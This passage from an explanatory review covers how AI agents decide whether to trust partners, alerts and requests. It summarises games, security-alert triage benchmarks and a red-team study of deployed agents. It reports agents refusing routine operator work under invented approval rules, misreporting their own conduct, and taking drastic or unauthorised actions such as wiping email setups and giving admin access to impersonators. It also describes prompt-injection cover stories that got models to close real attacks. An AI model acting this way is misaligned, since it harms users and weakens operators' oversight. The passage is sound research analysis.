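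Some models check a lot whatever happens, so Chen compared each model with a copy that had no memory of earlier games. If the model with memory checks less than the copy when its partner has always been right, the difference measures how much trust it has formed.

| Model | Checks per game, no memory | Partner always right | Partner wrong in first game only | Share of checks on that partner, no memory | Share after the early failure |
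|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 24% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 24% | 25% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 7% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 3% | 28% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 14% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 | 26% | 22% |

With a reliable partner, the first four models cut their checking by roughly 60% to 85%. A single failure in the first game eliminated this reduction for Gemini 3.1 Pro and shrank it for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1, but Sonnet 4.6 still checked as little as it did with a perfect partner. Chen reports that trust recovered more slowly than it formed. Models began checking a partner less within a few games if its record was clean, but after an early failure most did not return to that level within the 11 games.

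The models also differed in which partners they checked after one early failure. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro directed far more of their checks at the partner that had failed, while the two Claude models spread theirs over the whole team. At the clinic, an agent that responded to one hoaxer by checking everyone would delay genuine senders.

This difference depended on when the failures occurred as well as on the model. When the partner failed in the first two games, Opus 4.6 aimed 53% of its checks at that partner and Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57%. When the two failures came in games 1 and 5, the shares were 37% and 24%. Both models were thus more suspicious of the partner whose failures came earlier. A rule that counts failures would treat both partners alike, and one that gives old evidence less weight would assign less trust to the partner that had failed more recently.

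Chen concludes that clustered failures sustain suspicion far longer than scattered ones, but the detailed figures, which cover only the two Claude models, show more narrowly that clustering changed where the models aimed their checks. It barely changed the total number of checks, which was about 2.1 a game for Sonnet 4.6 and between 2.2 and 2.3 for Opus 4.6 under both patterns. In one exception, when the partner was right for three games and then failed twice in a row, Opus 4.6 aimed only 27% of its checks at it, less than after two scattered failures. The good start may have protected the partner's reputation.

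In the games with failures, Gemini 2.5 Flash checked most, yet its agents survived only 44% of the time, compared with 84% for GPT-5.1. Almost all of the Gemini agents' deaths came in rounds where nobody volunteered. The rules penalize hesitation heavily, so this result is relevant to a channel that reports cardiac arrests but would not apply to one where waiting is harmless.

Each model played only five runs with the reliable partner and ten with each pattern of failures, and the puzzles were simple arithmetic. The large reductions in checking are still fairly well supported. The differences between models are less certain, and Chen treats them as descriptive.

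### Choosing the best action

Chen's game can show whether a model trusts a partner more or less, but not how much it should. For *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) wrote 324 scenarios in which the prompt states every probability and cost, so that they could calculate the best action at each of three steps. In one scenario, the model has three jobs to assign, the first and third of type X and the second of type Y. It can delegate each job to a partner for free or pay for a backup that always succeeds but reveals nothing about the partner.

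The partner is either good or weak at each type of job, with a 70% chance of being good. A good partner succeeds 90% of the time and a weak one 30%, so the first job has a 72% chance of success. A failure means a loss of 4, so the average loss from delegating is 0.28 × 4 = 1.12, less than the backup's 1.80.

Suppose the first job succeeds. Bayes' rule raises the chance that the partner is good at X from 70% to 0.63 ÷ 0.72 = 87.5%. A software update then has a 40% chance of resetting the partner's ability at X, after which the partner has a 50% chance of being good at it. This lowers the overall chance that the partner is good at X to 0.6 × 87.5% + 0.4 × 50% = 72.5%, so the third job has a 73.5% chance of success. Failure would cost 12, so delegating costs 3.18 on average. The backup costs 3.50, so the model should delegate. If the first job had failed, the same steps would give a 51% chance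 of success and an average cost of 5.88, so the model should buy the backup.

The second job is irrelevant to this choice because it concerns only Y. If the partner fails at it, a model makes a mistake if it then trusts the partner less in general and buys the backup for the third job. The clinic's agent would make the same mistake if it doubted a stranger because a faulty monitor had sent false requests.

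The first decision also matters for the third job. Using the backup for all X jobs and delegating only Y costs 7.54 in total, while starting with delegation costs 6.63. Of the 0.91 saved, 0.68 comes from the first job and 0.23 from knowing more about the partner before the third.

Chu and Huang tested seven models. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three steps in 96.9% of scenarios, followed by Gemini 3.8 Flash at 81.5%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 77.8%, GPT-6 Luna at 74.7%, Claude Sonnet 5 at 62.3%, Claude Haiku 4.5 at 58.3% and Qwen3.8 27B at 56.5%. Some of the errors by the Qwen and DeepSeek models were answers the scoring software couldn't read, which ended the scenario early.

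Most of the models bought too many checks. In 32 scenarios no available check was worth its price, but Sonnet 5 bought one in 29 of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26, and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. Of the 108 unnecessary checks the models bought, 61 would have been useless even if they had been free, because no result could have improved a later decision. Some models also skipped worthwhile checks, as Haiku 4.5 did in 8 of 42 scenarios.

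A model that changed its choice in response to evidence did not always choose well. In 36 pairs of scenarios that differed only in the partner's history, Sonnet 5 always changed or kept its choice when it should have, but it made the best choice in both scenarios of only 31 pairs. In one pair, the best choice was to keep the basic contract after a success and switch to one that rewards performance after a failure. Sonnet 5 chose the performance contract after a success and an even more protective one after a failure. It was right to be more cautious after the failure, but it was too cautious in both scenarios.

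Some models were worse at learning from ordinary work than at paying for information. In 15 scenarios, the best first step cost slightly more up front but revealed something useful about a partner. Sonnet 5 took that step only once, and Haiku 4.5 never did. Chu and Huang matched seven of these scenarios with versions in which the model could buy the information as an explicit audit, and Sonnet 5 bought it every time. An agent like this might call reception about a message but fail to check a few unlikely messages at random to keep its estimate of the base rate accurate.

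Supplying the exact probabilities improved decisions only slightly. In 24 scenarios, Chu and Huang compared each model's decisions with and without the correct Bayesian beliefs in the prompt, keeping the history the same. With them, Haiku 4.5 corrected six decisions but got five others wrong that it had previously got right, and GPT-6 Luna corrected four and got three wrong. If the clinic tells its agent that 5 messages in 1,000 are genuine, the agent may still choose badly between ignoring, checking and acting. An ordinary program can do that arithmetic once the agent has judged the evidence. The benchmark ran each scenario only once per model and provided no tools. A model that could use a calculator might do better.

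### Senders with something to gain

A partner who makes honest mistakes is different from a sender who benefits from being believed. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, compared models with a mathematical account of how a listener should allow for a speaker's motives. In this account, the speaker chooses words to maximise:

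λ × listener's gain + (1 − λ) × speaker's gain

Here λ runs from 0 for a selfish speaker to 1 for a purely generous one. The listener infers from the words what the speaker probably knows. If a selfish thief would ask for the drug store to be opened whether or not anyone had collapsed, the request is no evidence of a collapse. The same request from someone with nothing to gain is much better evidence.

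In the simplest experiment, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimated the difference between the numbers of blue and yellow dots in a picture, then saw another player's number. They shifted their estimates further towards that number when they had secretly seen the player's real answer than when the player had offered it as advice. They also shifted less when the players were competing. Asking the models to reason step by step made them shift further in every condition, typically much further than people do.

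In a second experiment, speakers with different relationships to the listener and different incentives recommended a financial product, a property or a medical treatment. For models without extended reasoning, the correlation between their judgements and the mathematical account was above 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement. Reasoning models scored between 0.32 and 0.72. When the models judged products from 300 real sponsored adverts in YouTube videos, the correlation fell below 0.2. Wu and colleagues attribute part of the fall to other details in the adverts that distracted the models from the speaker's motives. Reminding the models to consider intentions and incentives improved the results substantially. These are older models, but motives are also hard to spot among the details of real inbox messages, so a similar reminder may be worth adding to the agent's instructions.

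Patients who exaggerate symptoms fall between honest partners and liars. Samanta and colleagues simulated patients who reported their symptoms accurately, exaggerated them, played them down, or insisted on their own diagnosis. By the middle of a conversation, the best models assigned about 80% probability to the correct style, but their errors in judging urgency stayed roughly constant throughout. Several medium and large models did better when the researchers added the model's own guess about the patient's style to the question. The clinic's agent could similarly record how a sender usually describes problems and then use that record to judge the message.

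### A real emergency after many false alarms

The closest laboratory test of the clinic's problem would give a model many false alarms in a row and then a real emergency. Failure-First, a project that tests AI safety failures, tried this with five scenarios and a very small model, DeepSeek-R1 1.5B. In one, a surgeon had dismissed 20 alerts about a patient's vital signs. When the patient's blood oxygen then fell to 85% and their heart rate reached 145, with signs of a severe allergic reaction, the model concluded that no alert was needed. After 25 false detections caused by rain, it also treated a real pedestrian as another false detection.

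This result justifies further testing but is not evidence of a cry-wolf effect. A model that small might have missed the emergencies even without earlier alarms, and it was never tested on the emergencies alone. Automatic grading was also unreliable. One method counted all five responses as failures, while another could grade only three and counted one as a failure. In addition, a person in authority had dismissed every earlier alarm in the scenarios, so the model may have been following the surgeon's apparent wishes rather than disbelieving the alert. A test could separate these explanations by keeping the false alarms but having nobody comment on them.

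Experiments on long histories suggest how larger models might do on such a test. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) asked 12 models yes-or-no questions, such as whether a piece of code was ready for release. The models answered each question either on its own or after 5 to 50 earlier questions whose answers were mostly "yes", mostly "no" or evenly mixed. The history changed a model's usual answer in about 15% of cases. Five earlier answers had about as much effect as fifty, and the effect was roughly twice as large on questions the model was unsure about.

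The direction of the change is less clear. Temkit concludes that history pushes models towards "no", but by the paper's own definition of its score, the figures show the opposite. After mostly "no" answers, "no" became about 11 percentage points less common. In two small models whose probabilities were measured directly, the probabilities also shifted towards "yes", whichever answer had dominated. The experiment is good evidence that earlier verdicts affect later ones, particularly in doubtful cases, but it doesn't show that a run of rejections makes a model reject the next item.

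A long record of bad behaviour can have a much larger effect when the model is dealing with the same partner. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of seven open models play cooperation games for up to 500 rounds. In 18 of 28 combinations of model and game, the players cooperated less when they could see more of the past rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time when it could see the last 2 rounds, but only 21% when it could see the last 80. With the longer history, one betrayal and the retaliation that followed stayed visible to the players for many rounds.

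When Liu and colleagues replaced the visible history with invented records of cooperation of the same length, cooperation largely recovered, so the length of the text wasn't the main cause of the decline. Removing step-by-step reasoning often reduced the decline too. But these players were partly reacting to their own earlier retaliation, while the clinic's agent doesn't cause the monitor's false alarms. The result applies better to a sender who gives up or becomes hostile after the agent has wrongly refused several requests.

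Models may also miss rare items within a single long text, much as baggage screeners miss rare weapons. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025), Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral models found a smaller share of the harmful passages when those passages made up less of the input. An agent that reads 1,000 messages in one batch could therefore overlook the 5 genuine ones, even if it had not learned from past requests to disbelieve them.

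### Rarer emergencies and real attackers

Real channels can be far more lopsided than these tests. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) reports that only about 0.01% of daily alerts in one large security operation were linked to true attacks. The rarest outcome in the coin task came up 25% of the time, and Chen's partner was right in at least 8 games out of 11. At those rates, a model often sees evidence that a source can be right, whereas the clinic's agent would see a genuine message only about once in 200.

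Small errors in probability also matter more when emergencies are rare. A model that estimates a 25% chance as 20% will usually make the same decision. But if the clinic should check a message with a 0.05% chance of being a real emergency and ignore one with a 0.005% chance, a model that can't distinguish the two can't determine whether to call reception.

Chen's unreliable partner also had no goal. It failed on a fixed schedule, regardless of how closely the others were checking, unlike an attacker who builds up trust to exploit it. Even so, GPT-5.1's average score was about a quarter lower when the partner was right for three games and then wrong for two than when it was always right. An attacker who chose when to lie could do more damage.

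## Tests of AI agents that sort mostly false alerts

An agent in a company's security centre usually starts from a single alert, such as a report that an employee has logged in from an unknown laptop. It can close the alert, search the logs for more evidence, pass it to a human analyst, or act on it, for example by cutting the laptop off from the network. Analysts can't investigate every alert, so companies want agents to close most of the false ones. But nobody normally looks at a closed alert again, so closing a real one can leave an attacker free to continue. In recent tests, some agents closed far too many real alerts, and others acted against far too many harmless targets.

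### A simulated company with a budget for false alarms

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) simulated a company modelled on what Google has published about its own systems. The simulated company has 200 employees, 343 devices and 35 kinds of log, which record about 415,000 events a day. Canale added 26 types of attack, such as an employee abusing emergency access, and harmless activity that looks similar, such as an engineer using the same access during a real outage.

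Canale compared detectors by the share of attacks they found before raising ten false alerts a day, a limit that reflects how little time analysts have. A detector that looked for known attack patterns found 73% of attacks in total but none within that limit, because it raised 4,640 false alerts a day. Another detector, which combined weak signals about the same person or machine and gave less weight to common ones, found 49% of attacks within the limit.

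Canale then had a language model sort the better detector's alerts. Canale gave the model up to 25 of the events behind each alert, along with context such as the employee's role and usual hours. The model labelled each alert "malicious", "benign" or "needs review" and gave its confidence. A "benign" label with at least 70% confidence closed the alert. Over a day and a half, the detector raised 114 alerts, 65 real and 49 false. The table compares two Google models, the small Gemini 3.1 flash-lite and the larger Gemini 4. In the third column, flash-lite could close an alert only if it was at least 90% confident and the detector's risk score was below 0.9.

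| | No model | Flash-lite | Flash-lite with limits | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alerts closed (of 49) | 0 | 45 | 38 | 44 |
| Alerts showing an attack that were closed (of 59) | 0 | 31 | 17 | 21 |
| Detected attacks left with no alert (of 39) | 0 | 17 | 11 | 12 |
| Attacks that reached analysts (of 73) | 39 | 22 | 28 | 27 |

Without limits, both models closed about 90% of the false alerts. But Gemini 4 also left analysts with no alert for 31% of the attacks that the detector had found, and flash-lite did so for 44%.

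### Closed alerts and lost attacks

The share of false alerts closed doesn't show this loss because it leaves out the real alerts. The analysts' impression would be just as misleading. With Gemini 4, 88% of the alerts they saw were real, up from 57%, but 12 attacks were missing from their queue.

The number of real alerts closed is more informative, but it can be higher than the number of attacks lost. One attack can set off several alerts, and analysts can find it if any of them gets through. In a later test with a different detector, Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that showed part of an attack but lost no attacks.

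The imaginary clinic often gets only one message about an emergency, so closing a genuine message can mean missing the emergency. Gemini 4 closed 90% of false alerts and 36% of alerts that showed an attack. If the clinic's agent closed fake and genuine messages at those rates, the clinic would save about 179,000 a month on needless responses compared with sending someone every time, but lose about 178,000 through missed emergencies, so the agent would save it almost nothing overall. With flash-lite's rates, the clinic would end up about 80,000 worse off. Calling reception about every message would cost only about 32,000 in total.

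### Why the models closed real alerts

Each model judged every alert separately, with no record of earlier ones, so these losses were not a cry-wolf effect, in which trust falls after a run of false alerts. The models didn't invent evidence either, since they cited only events they had been shown.

The prompt may have contributed. Canale told the models that legitimate activity that looks suspicious is common, and listed six innocent explanations, including nightly backups and travel. Canale gave no examples of attacks and didn't mention the consequences of missing one, although most of the alerts in this queue were real. Canale didn't try a different kind of prompt, so the size of any effect is unknown.

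An attacker can make the problem worse with a plausible excuse. Canale had an automated attacker write text in places that an intruder controls, such as a program's name or the reason given for using emergency access. The attacker saw only the verdict and could try again. Its cover stories included made-up ticket numbers and claims that a team had authorised the work. Of 27 attacks that flash-lite had kept open, the attacker got it to close 15 within eight tries. Gemini 4 closed 4 of 24 within four tries. In a separate test, planted instructions such as "classify as benign" worked much less well. They got flash-lite to close one attack, but also to keep open three that it would otherwise have closed. They did not get Gemini 4 to close any, and it judged cases with planted text to be malicious. Canale had told the models to treat all such text as data and never as instructions, but this does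 not protect against false data.

### Reinforcement learning and the price of a miss

Canale also trained a much smaller open model, Qwen3-4B, to sort alerts. Canale first used supervised training, in which the model learns from labelled examples, and then reinforcement learning, in which it tries several answers to each alert and training favours those with higher scores. Canale left some types of attack out of the training data to test the model on unfamiliar ones.

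After one round of supervised training, the model closed 36% of alerts about unfamiliar attacks and 11% of alerts about familiar ones. Canale ran reinforcement learning six times from that starting point, and every run raised both figures, to between 43% and 86% for unfamiliar attacks and between 14% and 34% for familiar ones. A second round of supervised training lowered them to 13% and 2%. Reinforcement learning also raised the share of false alerts closed from 89% to between 94% and 99%, so anyone who looked only at false alerts would have preferred it.

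The scoring offers a possible explanation. Leaving aside points for citing the right evidence, the model earned 1 point for closing a false alert and lost 1 for closing a real one. It earned half a point for sending a real alert to review and nothing for sending a false one. If an alert has a probability p of being real, the average scores are:

closing: (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p

review: 0.5p

Closing therefore scores higher whenever p is below 40%. At the clinic, a model trained with this scoring would score best by closing a message with a 17% chance of being genuine, even though the threshold for acting is 0.2%.

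Canale treats this explanation as a hypothesis. Making the penalty for closing an attack five times as large lowers the break-even point to about 15%. Wrongful closures of unfamiliar attacks fell from 57% to 43% in one run but rose from 68% to 70% in another. The results were mixed partly because this training method rates each answer relative to the model's other answers to the same alert, then rescales the ratings. If the only answers are "close" and "review", a penalty of 5 has the same effect as a penalty of 1.

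The result may also be narrower than it seems. Of the 83 alerts about unfamiliar attacks, 56 concerned one type, the use of emergency access when there was no emergency. When the training data covered every type of attack, reinforcement learning reduced wrongful closures from 27% to 16%, though this was tested in only one run.

### Limiting what the model may close

In Canale's recommended system, a fixed policy sends every alert with a risk score of 0.9 or more straight to analysts, and some rare, severe alerts also bypass the model. The model can close other alerts only if it is at least 90% confident. The system also has a better detector, which treats people, devices and programs as more suspicious when they are linked to suspicious ones.

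Across three simulated two-day periods, the detector found 127 of 209 attacks. Of those 127, 102 would have reached analysts whatever the model answered, and the other 25 depended on its verdict. Gemini 4 lost none of the 25 and cut false alerts from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. In three new periods, it lost four attacks.

The policy explains less of this improvement than the figure of 102 suggests. Canale replayed the recorded answers with parts of the system removed. Without restrictions, Gemini 4 would have lost only 4 of the 127 attacks. The limits on closing prevented those four losses but added 2.5 false alerts a day. Applying the policy before the model instead of afterwards changed no decisions, but it cut calls to the model by 19% and got the riskiest alerts to analysts sooner. The limits are more useful with a weaker model. With a small local model after one round of supervised training,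 they prevented about seven losses, but the model still lost 15 of the 25 attacks that depended on it.

The better detector made the largest difference. In one period, Gemini 4 passed 37% of all attacks to analysts with the simpler detector and 67% with the better one, for the same number of false alerts. The better detector raises alerts about several of the people and machines that an attack touches, so the model misses the attack only if it closes all of them. The clinic could get similar protection only if an emergency produced several independent reports.

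### Agents that act too soon

In a further simulation, Canale let the model's verdicts trigger containment, such as cutting a machine off from the network. The automatic system contained 17 attacks, typically in about 9 minutes. When people reviewed every alert, they contained 32 but typically took about 29 minutes. The automatic system took about 16 actions a day, two of them against harmless activity, so its main fault was still missing attacks.

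*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) reports the opposite fault. In each episode, an agent had 15 steps to investigate an attack while a simulated intruder moved from a phishing email towards stealing data. The agent could read logs, alerts and emails, and it could isolate a computer, block a web domain or reset a user's account. Barnes ran 40 episodes with each of four models. Newer versions have since replaced all four.

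| Model | Episodes with any containment | Episodes with a wrong containment | Average step of first containment | Containments after checking trusted evidence on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 4.1 | 37.5% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 9.0 | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 8.6 | 42.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 10.6 | 39.2% |

When the models acted, they identified the real threat, but they often acted against harmless targets as well, taking roughly four wrong actions for every ten right ones. In a real company, isolating the wrong server could shut down a service that customers depend on.

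Barnes calls Sonnet 4.5 partly calibrated because it waited longest and had the lowest false-positive rate. But every episode included a real attack, so the 15 episodes in which Sonnet 4.5 took no containment action may be misses rather than good judgement. In the 25 episodes where it acted, it hit a wrong target in 18 (72%), compared with 70% for DeepSeek 3.2, 77% for Gemini 3 and 83% for GPT-5.2. Most of the gap in false-positive rate between Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 therefore comes from how often they acted. Sonnet 4.5's longer investigations also didn't make its actions much better founded, since it had checked trusted evidence about the target before only 39% of them.

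### When a search finds nothing

An agent that investigates before deciding can still misread what it finds. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) replayed four days of recorded network activity that included a multi-stage attack. GPT-4.1 searched the logs and decided whether to dismiss or pass on each of 1,247 alerts, 225 of which were related to the attack. They compared five ways of organising its work. The simplest, which made a few searches and then decided, missed 40% of the attack alerts. The most expensive, in which the model wrote and answered questions to check its own decision, missed 70%.

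Many of the mistakes followed searches that returned no records. With one method, the model dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found nothing, compared with 30.3% when they found something. An empty result can mean that the alert is harmless or that the agent searched in the wrong place. The clinic's agent would make the same mistake if it closed a message about someone in the car park because reception saw nobody from a window that doesn't overlook it.

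Tsegai and colleagues then designed a system called AIDA, in which one agent investigates and proposes a decision, a second challenges it, and a third decides. They told the agents that missing an attack is much worse than passing a harmless alert to an analyst, and that an empty search is not evidence that an alert is harmless. AIDA missed only 7 of the 225 attack alerts and passed on about 12 harmless ones. It sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14% for the other methods, but nearly all the additional alerts were real attacks.

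In a smaller test, AIDA's investigator working alone caught 50 of 54 attack alerts, the same number as the full system, so the debate between agents doesn't seem to have prevented the misses. The other two agents mainly reduced false alarms, from five to one. The improvement more likely came from the investigator's instructions, but these include advice on recognising attacks as well as the statement about costs, and the study didn't test the two separately.

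In *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance*, Fadurudeen (2026) isolated the effect of a single instruction. An assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 received a location, its current weather and any official warnings, then gave advice and a severity rating. With a plain prompt, it raised some alarm on 28 of 32 quiet days with no warnings (87.5%). Fadurudeen then added one sentence telling the model to say plainly when there were no active alerts and not to invent urgency. False alarms fell to 10 (31.3%).

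The fall is less dramatic than it looks, since 27 of the original 28 alarms were rated only "minor". With the assistant's full prompt, which also contained the sentence, the model raised no false alarms. It raised only one when the sentence was removed, so other parts of that prompt must have had much the same effect. Fadurudeen also couldn't establish whether the added sentence made the model play down real warnings, because the automatic measure used for that comparison was unreliable.

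Without access to official warnings, the same model made both kinds of error. It raised an alarm on 31 of the 32 quiet days, but implied there was no threat in 26 of the 69 cases with an active warning. Telling it to admit that it couldn't see warnings didn't reduce false reassurance, which it then gave in 31 of the 69 cases. The clinic's agent should record "reception saw nobody" and "reception didn't answer" as different results.

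### Why the errors go in opposite directions

The weather test is the best evidence that instructions can change which way an agent errs, because only one sentence differed between its two versions. Comparing Canale's test, whose prompt listed innocent explanations, with AIDA's, whose prompt warned about missed attacks, also suggests this, but those two tests used different models and alerts.

The way an agent reviews its decisions can also affect which errors it makes. Tsegai and colleagues had GPT-4.1 reconsider its decisions on the same alerts in two ways. When it criticised its own answer, it mostly changed dismissals into escalations, correcting 16 decisions but turning 79 correct ones into errors. When it answered verification questions, it corrected 25 decisions but turned 132 correct ones into errors, and this time it missed many real attacks by dismissing alerts it had planned to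 escalate.

The available actions may also bias an agent toward one kind of answer. Barnes listed every containment tool in the prompt, with usage examples for each. Fadurudeen's assistant had to fill in a "primary concern" field even on a quiet day. In Canale's main test, by contrast, the model had no way to contain a threat, and a confident "benign" was enough to end a case. Nobody has yet varied only the available actions in these tests, so this explanation remains a guess.

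Scoring can change an agent's behaviour if developers train it on the scores, as Canale did with the small model. In a test without training, scoring mainly affects which errors look serious. Barnes's scoring deducts half a point for a wrong containment and nothing for letting an attack continue, so it favours an agent that does nothing over one that contains only harmless targets. *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026), which tested an agent built at Amazon Web Services, by contrast gave missed attacks far more weight than false alarms. The agent caught 97.1% of real incidents and scored 0.94 out of 1, although it rejected only 73.4% of false ones.

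The same error rates look less serious when most of the test cases are real. Of the 794 cases that Begimher and colleagues used, 60% were real, so about 84% of the alerts their agent flagged were real. With the same error rates, the clinic's agent would flag nearly all 5 genuine messages and about 265 fakes, so fewer than 2% of the flagged messages would be genuine.

Models also differ under identical conditions. In Barnes's test, GPT-5.2 first acted at about step 4 and Sonnet 4.5 at about step 11.

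### From simulated queues to real ones

Simulated queues are good for comparing systems that differ in one part, using the same alerts. Canale's finding that a better detector reduces the model's losses comes from such a comparison. The error rates are much less likely to carry over to real queues. In the periods used to test the models, Canale's simulated company of 200 people suffered about 49 attacks a day, and all its logs were complete. The recommended system detected 88% of attacks of the types used to tune its rules but only 17% of the other types, before the language model made any difference. On real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, with a limit of 100 false alerts a day, Canale's detectors found the activity of a team playing the attackers only once.

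A test can also be easier than it looks. In the alerts that Tsegai and colleagues used, 220 of the 225 related to the attack came from two rules about web-server errors, and neither rule produced any harmless alerts. An agent that passed on every web-server error would have caught two more than AIDA, with no false alarms. AIDA also did well on a second recording, catching 19 of 20 real alerts where only 6% of all alerts were real. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) reports strong overall results for language models on two small sets of alerts. However, one set had 50 real and 50 false alerts, and the other had only 5 real ones, too few to measure a detection rate precisely.

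Data from real security centres can avoid some of these problems. In *CORTEX*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2025) used several thousand recorded investigations to test a group of agents that passes on an alert if any of its checks finds a reason to. They report a false-positive rate of 14.2% for the group, compared with 24.9% for a single agent. But they calculated this rate on the alerts that the system judged not to need action, so it is unclear whether the rate counts false alarms or missed threats.

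The tests also don't measure how a long run of false alerts affects an agent. Canale and Tsegai and colleagues presented each alert separately, and Wei and colleagues prevented their agents from carrying information from one alert to the next. Their results show how readily an agent dismisses an alert when it has no history, but not whether it would treat the 300th alert differently from the first. An operator could test this by running the same alerts twice, once in separate sessions and once in a single long session, and comparing how many real alerts the agent closed.

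## Reports from deployed agents

The agents in those tests hadn't spent weeks on a job, saved notes about it or dealt with a regular operator. A deployed agent may have done all of these, so a run of hostile requests could also change how it treats the people it works for. For example, an agent that has been posting to a forum for weeks might receive 18 hostile prompts, sent as a test over its operator's own chat channel, and refuse them. When its operator then makes a routine request, the agent might refuse that too, citing approval rules that do not exist. It might recover after seeing its earlier work, but relapse about five hours later.

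This would be over-refusal, which means declining legitimate requests because they resemble, or follow, illegitimate ones.

### Why an agent might refuse its operator

Some suspicion would be reasonable in this imaginary case, because the attacks come through the operator's channel. If an account sends ordinary requests for weeks and then 18 attacks in a row, someone may have stolen it. That would be a reason to confirm the operator's identity another way or to refuse requests that could do harm, but not a good reason to refuse routine work. It also wouldn't explain the invented rules.

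The hostile prompts and the agent's 18 refusals could also affect it just by staying in its context. Simhi and colleagues found that refusals tend to carry over to the next question, though only slightly when they held the question fixed. Carryover would explain the recovery, since the earlier work gives the agent examples of itself saying yes. It could also explain the relapse. Long-running agents periodically replace their context with a summary (compaction), and a summary that kept the attacks but dropped the earlier work would return the agent to its state before the recovery.

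Stored memory could have the same effect. OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, keeps an agent's operating instructions in text files that the agent can edit, and adds them to the model's context on every turn. If an agent under attack writes "all requests need approval" in one of them, it will later read its own note as a rule. That would explain both the rules and the relapse, and the operator could check by reading the files.

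Chance is harder to rule out than it looks. Suppose an agent like this wrongly refuses 1 in 100 routine requests, regardless of what came before. If 200 operators ran a similar test, about two would see a refusal immediately afterwards, and those two would be the most likely to report it. Two refusals with a recovery in between are less likely to be chance, but they aren't independent evidence because they come from the same agent with the same history.

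The simplest explanation for the whole sequence would be text left over in the agent's context or saved notes. The shared channel would probably make things worse by leading the agent to associate the attacks with the operator. One uncontrolled case can't show how much each factor contributed.

### Six agents and twenty researchers

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, describe real cases, most of which show the opposite fault. They set up six OpenClaw agents, four running on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an owner, an email account, access to a chat server and the ability to run commands on its own machine. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break them.

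The agents ran commands, moved files and looked things up for almost anyone who asked, including people who were not their owners, as long as the request didn't look harmful. One researcher told an agent called Ash that time was running out and asked for a list of recent emails. Ash sent 124 records, mostly of other people's mail, and then the full text of nine unrelated messages.

Another agent refused when a stranger asked for the social security number contained in an email. When the stranger then asked for the whole email, the agent sent it, including the social security number and a bank account number. It had judged the request by how it sounded rather than by whether the stranger had a right to the information. At the imaginary clinic, an agent like this might refuse to "unlock the drug store" but agree to "run the morning opening routine", which unlocks everything.

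Ash was also inconsistent in identifying its owner. A researcher who had already made several suspicious requests changed their display name to the owner's. In the same channel, Ash checked the account's permanent ID, saw that it was not the owner's, and refused. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash could not see the earlier conversation there, so it accepted the name, deleted its own memory and instruction files, and handed over administrative access.

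Ash's suspicion didn't carry over from one channel to another, because its trust depended on the text it had in front of it. A clinic whose agent starts each conversation afresh would avoid the imaginary forum agent's problem but would be very vulnerable to this one, unless the clinic kept a record of accounts and their IDs that the agent could use in every conversation.

An agent's saved memory can also contain a stranger's instructions. A researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and to save a link to it in memory. The researcher could still edit the document, and later added "holidays" on which agents had to behave in certain ways. Ash followed them. It tried to get other agents to shut down, removed people from the server and shared the document with other agents. An agent therefore can't tell just by reading a saved rule whether its owner made it.

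### Disproportionate responses and refusals

Some failures are hard to label as too much or too little trust. A researcher asked Ash to keep a made-up password secret from Ash's owner, then to delete the email containing it. Ash had no tool for deleting single emails, so after the researcher approved the idea twice, it wiped its local email setup. This cut it off from its owner's mail but left the email on the provider's server. The researcher had no authority over the mailbox, so Ash was too trusting. But its larger fault was taking such a drastic step when it could have suggested changing the password.

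Ash later posted about the episode as proof that it would refuse harmful requests "even from authority figures". An agent's own account of an incident can evidently be unreliable about whom it trusted, which is a reason not to use such accounts as its memory.

In another case, Ash trusted one person too much and served everyone else too little as a result. It had published the names of six researchers without asking. One of them complained and rejected each remedy as inadequate. Ash deleted the names from its memory files, showed the changes it had made, and finally agreed to leave the server. It told other users that it was done responding, but kept replying when someone new addressed it. More than an hour later, its owner told it to stay, and it agreed at once. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues think the pressure worked because the complaint was justified.

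The clearest refusal of an ordinary request came from an agent called Doug. A researcher asked it to arrange a meeting with its owner. Doug became suspicious and declined, but gave away the owner's private email address in the process, so its suspicion made it less helpful without making it safer.

Five other attempts failed. The agents resisted malicious instructions broadcast to them, recognised an attempt at manipulation, and would not help to forge an email, tamper with data directly or hand over their configuration files. One agent also warned another that a researcher was manipulating it, and the two agreed on a safety policy. Sharing warnings is useful when they are right, but it could also spread one agent's false suspicion to all of them.

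Most of these failures involved too much trust, but the study can't show that over-refusal is rarer. The researchers were trying to make agents comply with bad requests, so they would seldom have noticed an agent that refused good ones. To find over-refusal, an owner has to make an ordinary request after the attacks.

### Suspecting that a situation is staged

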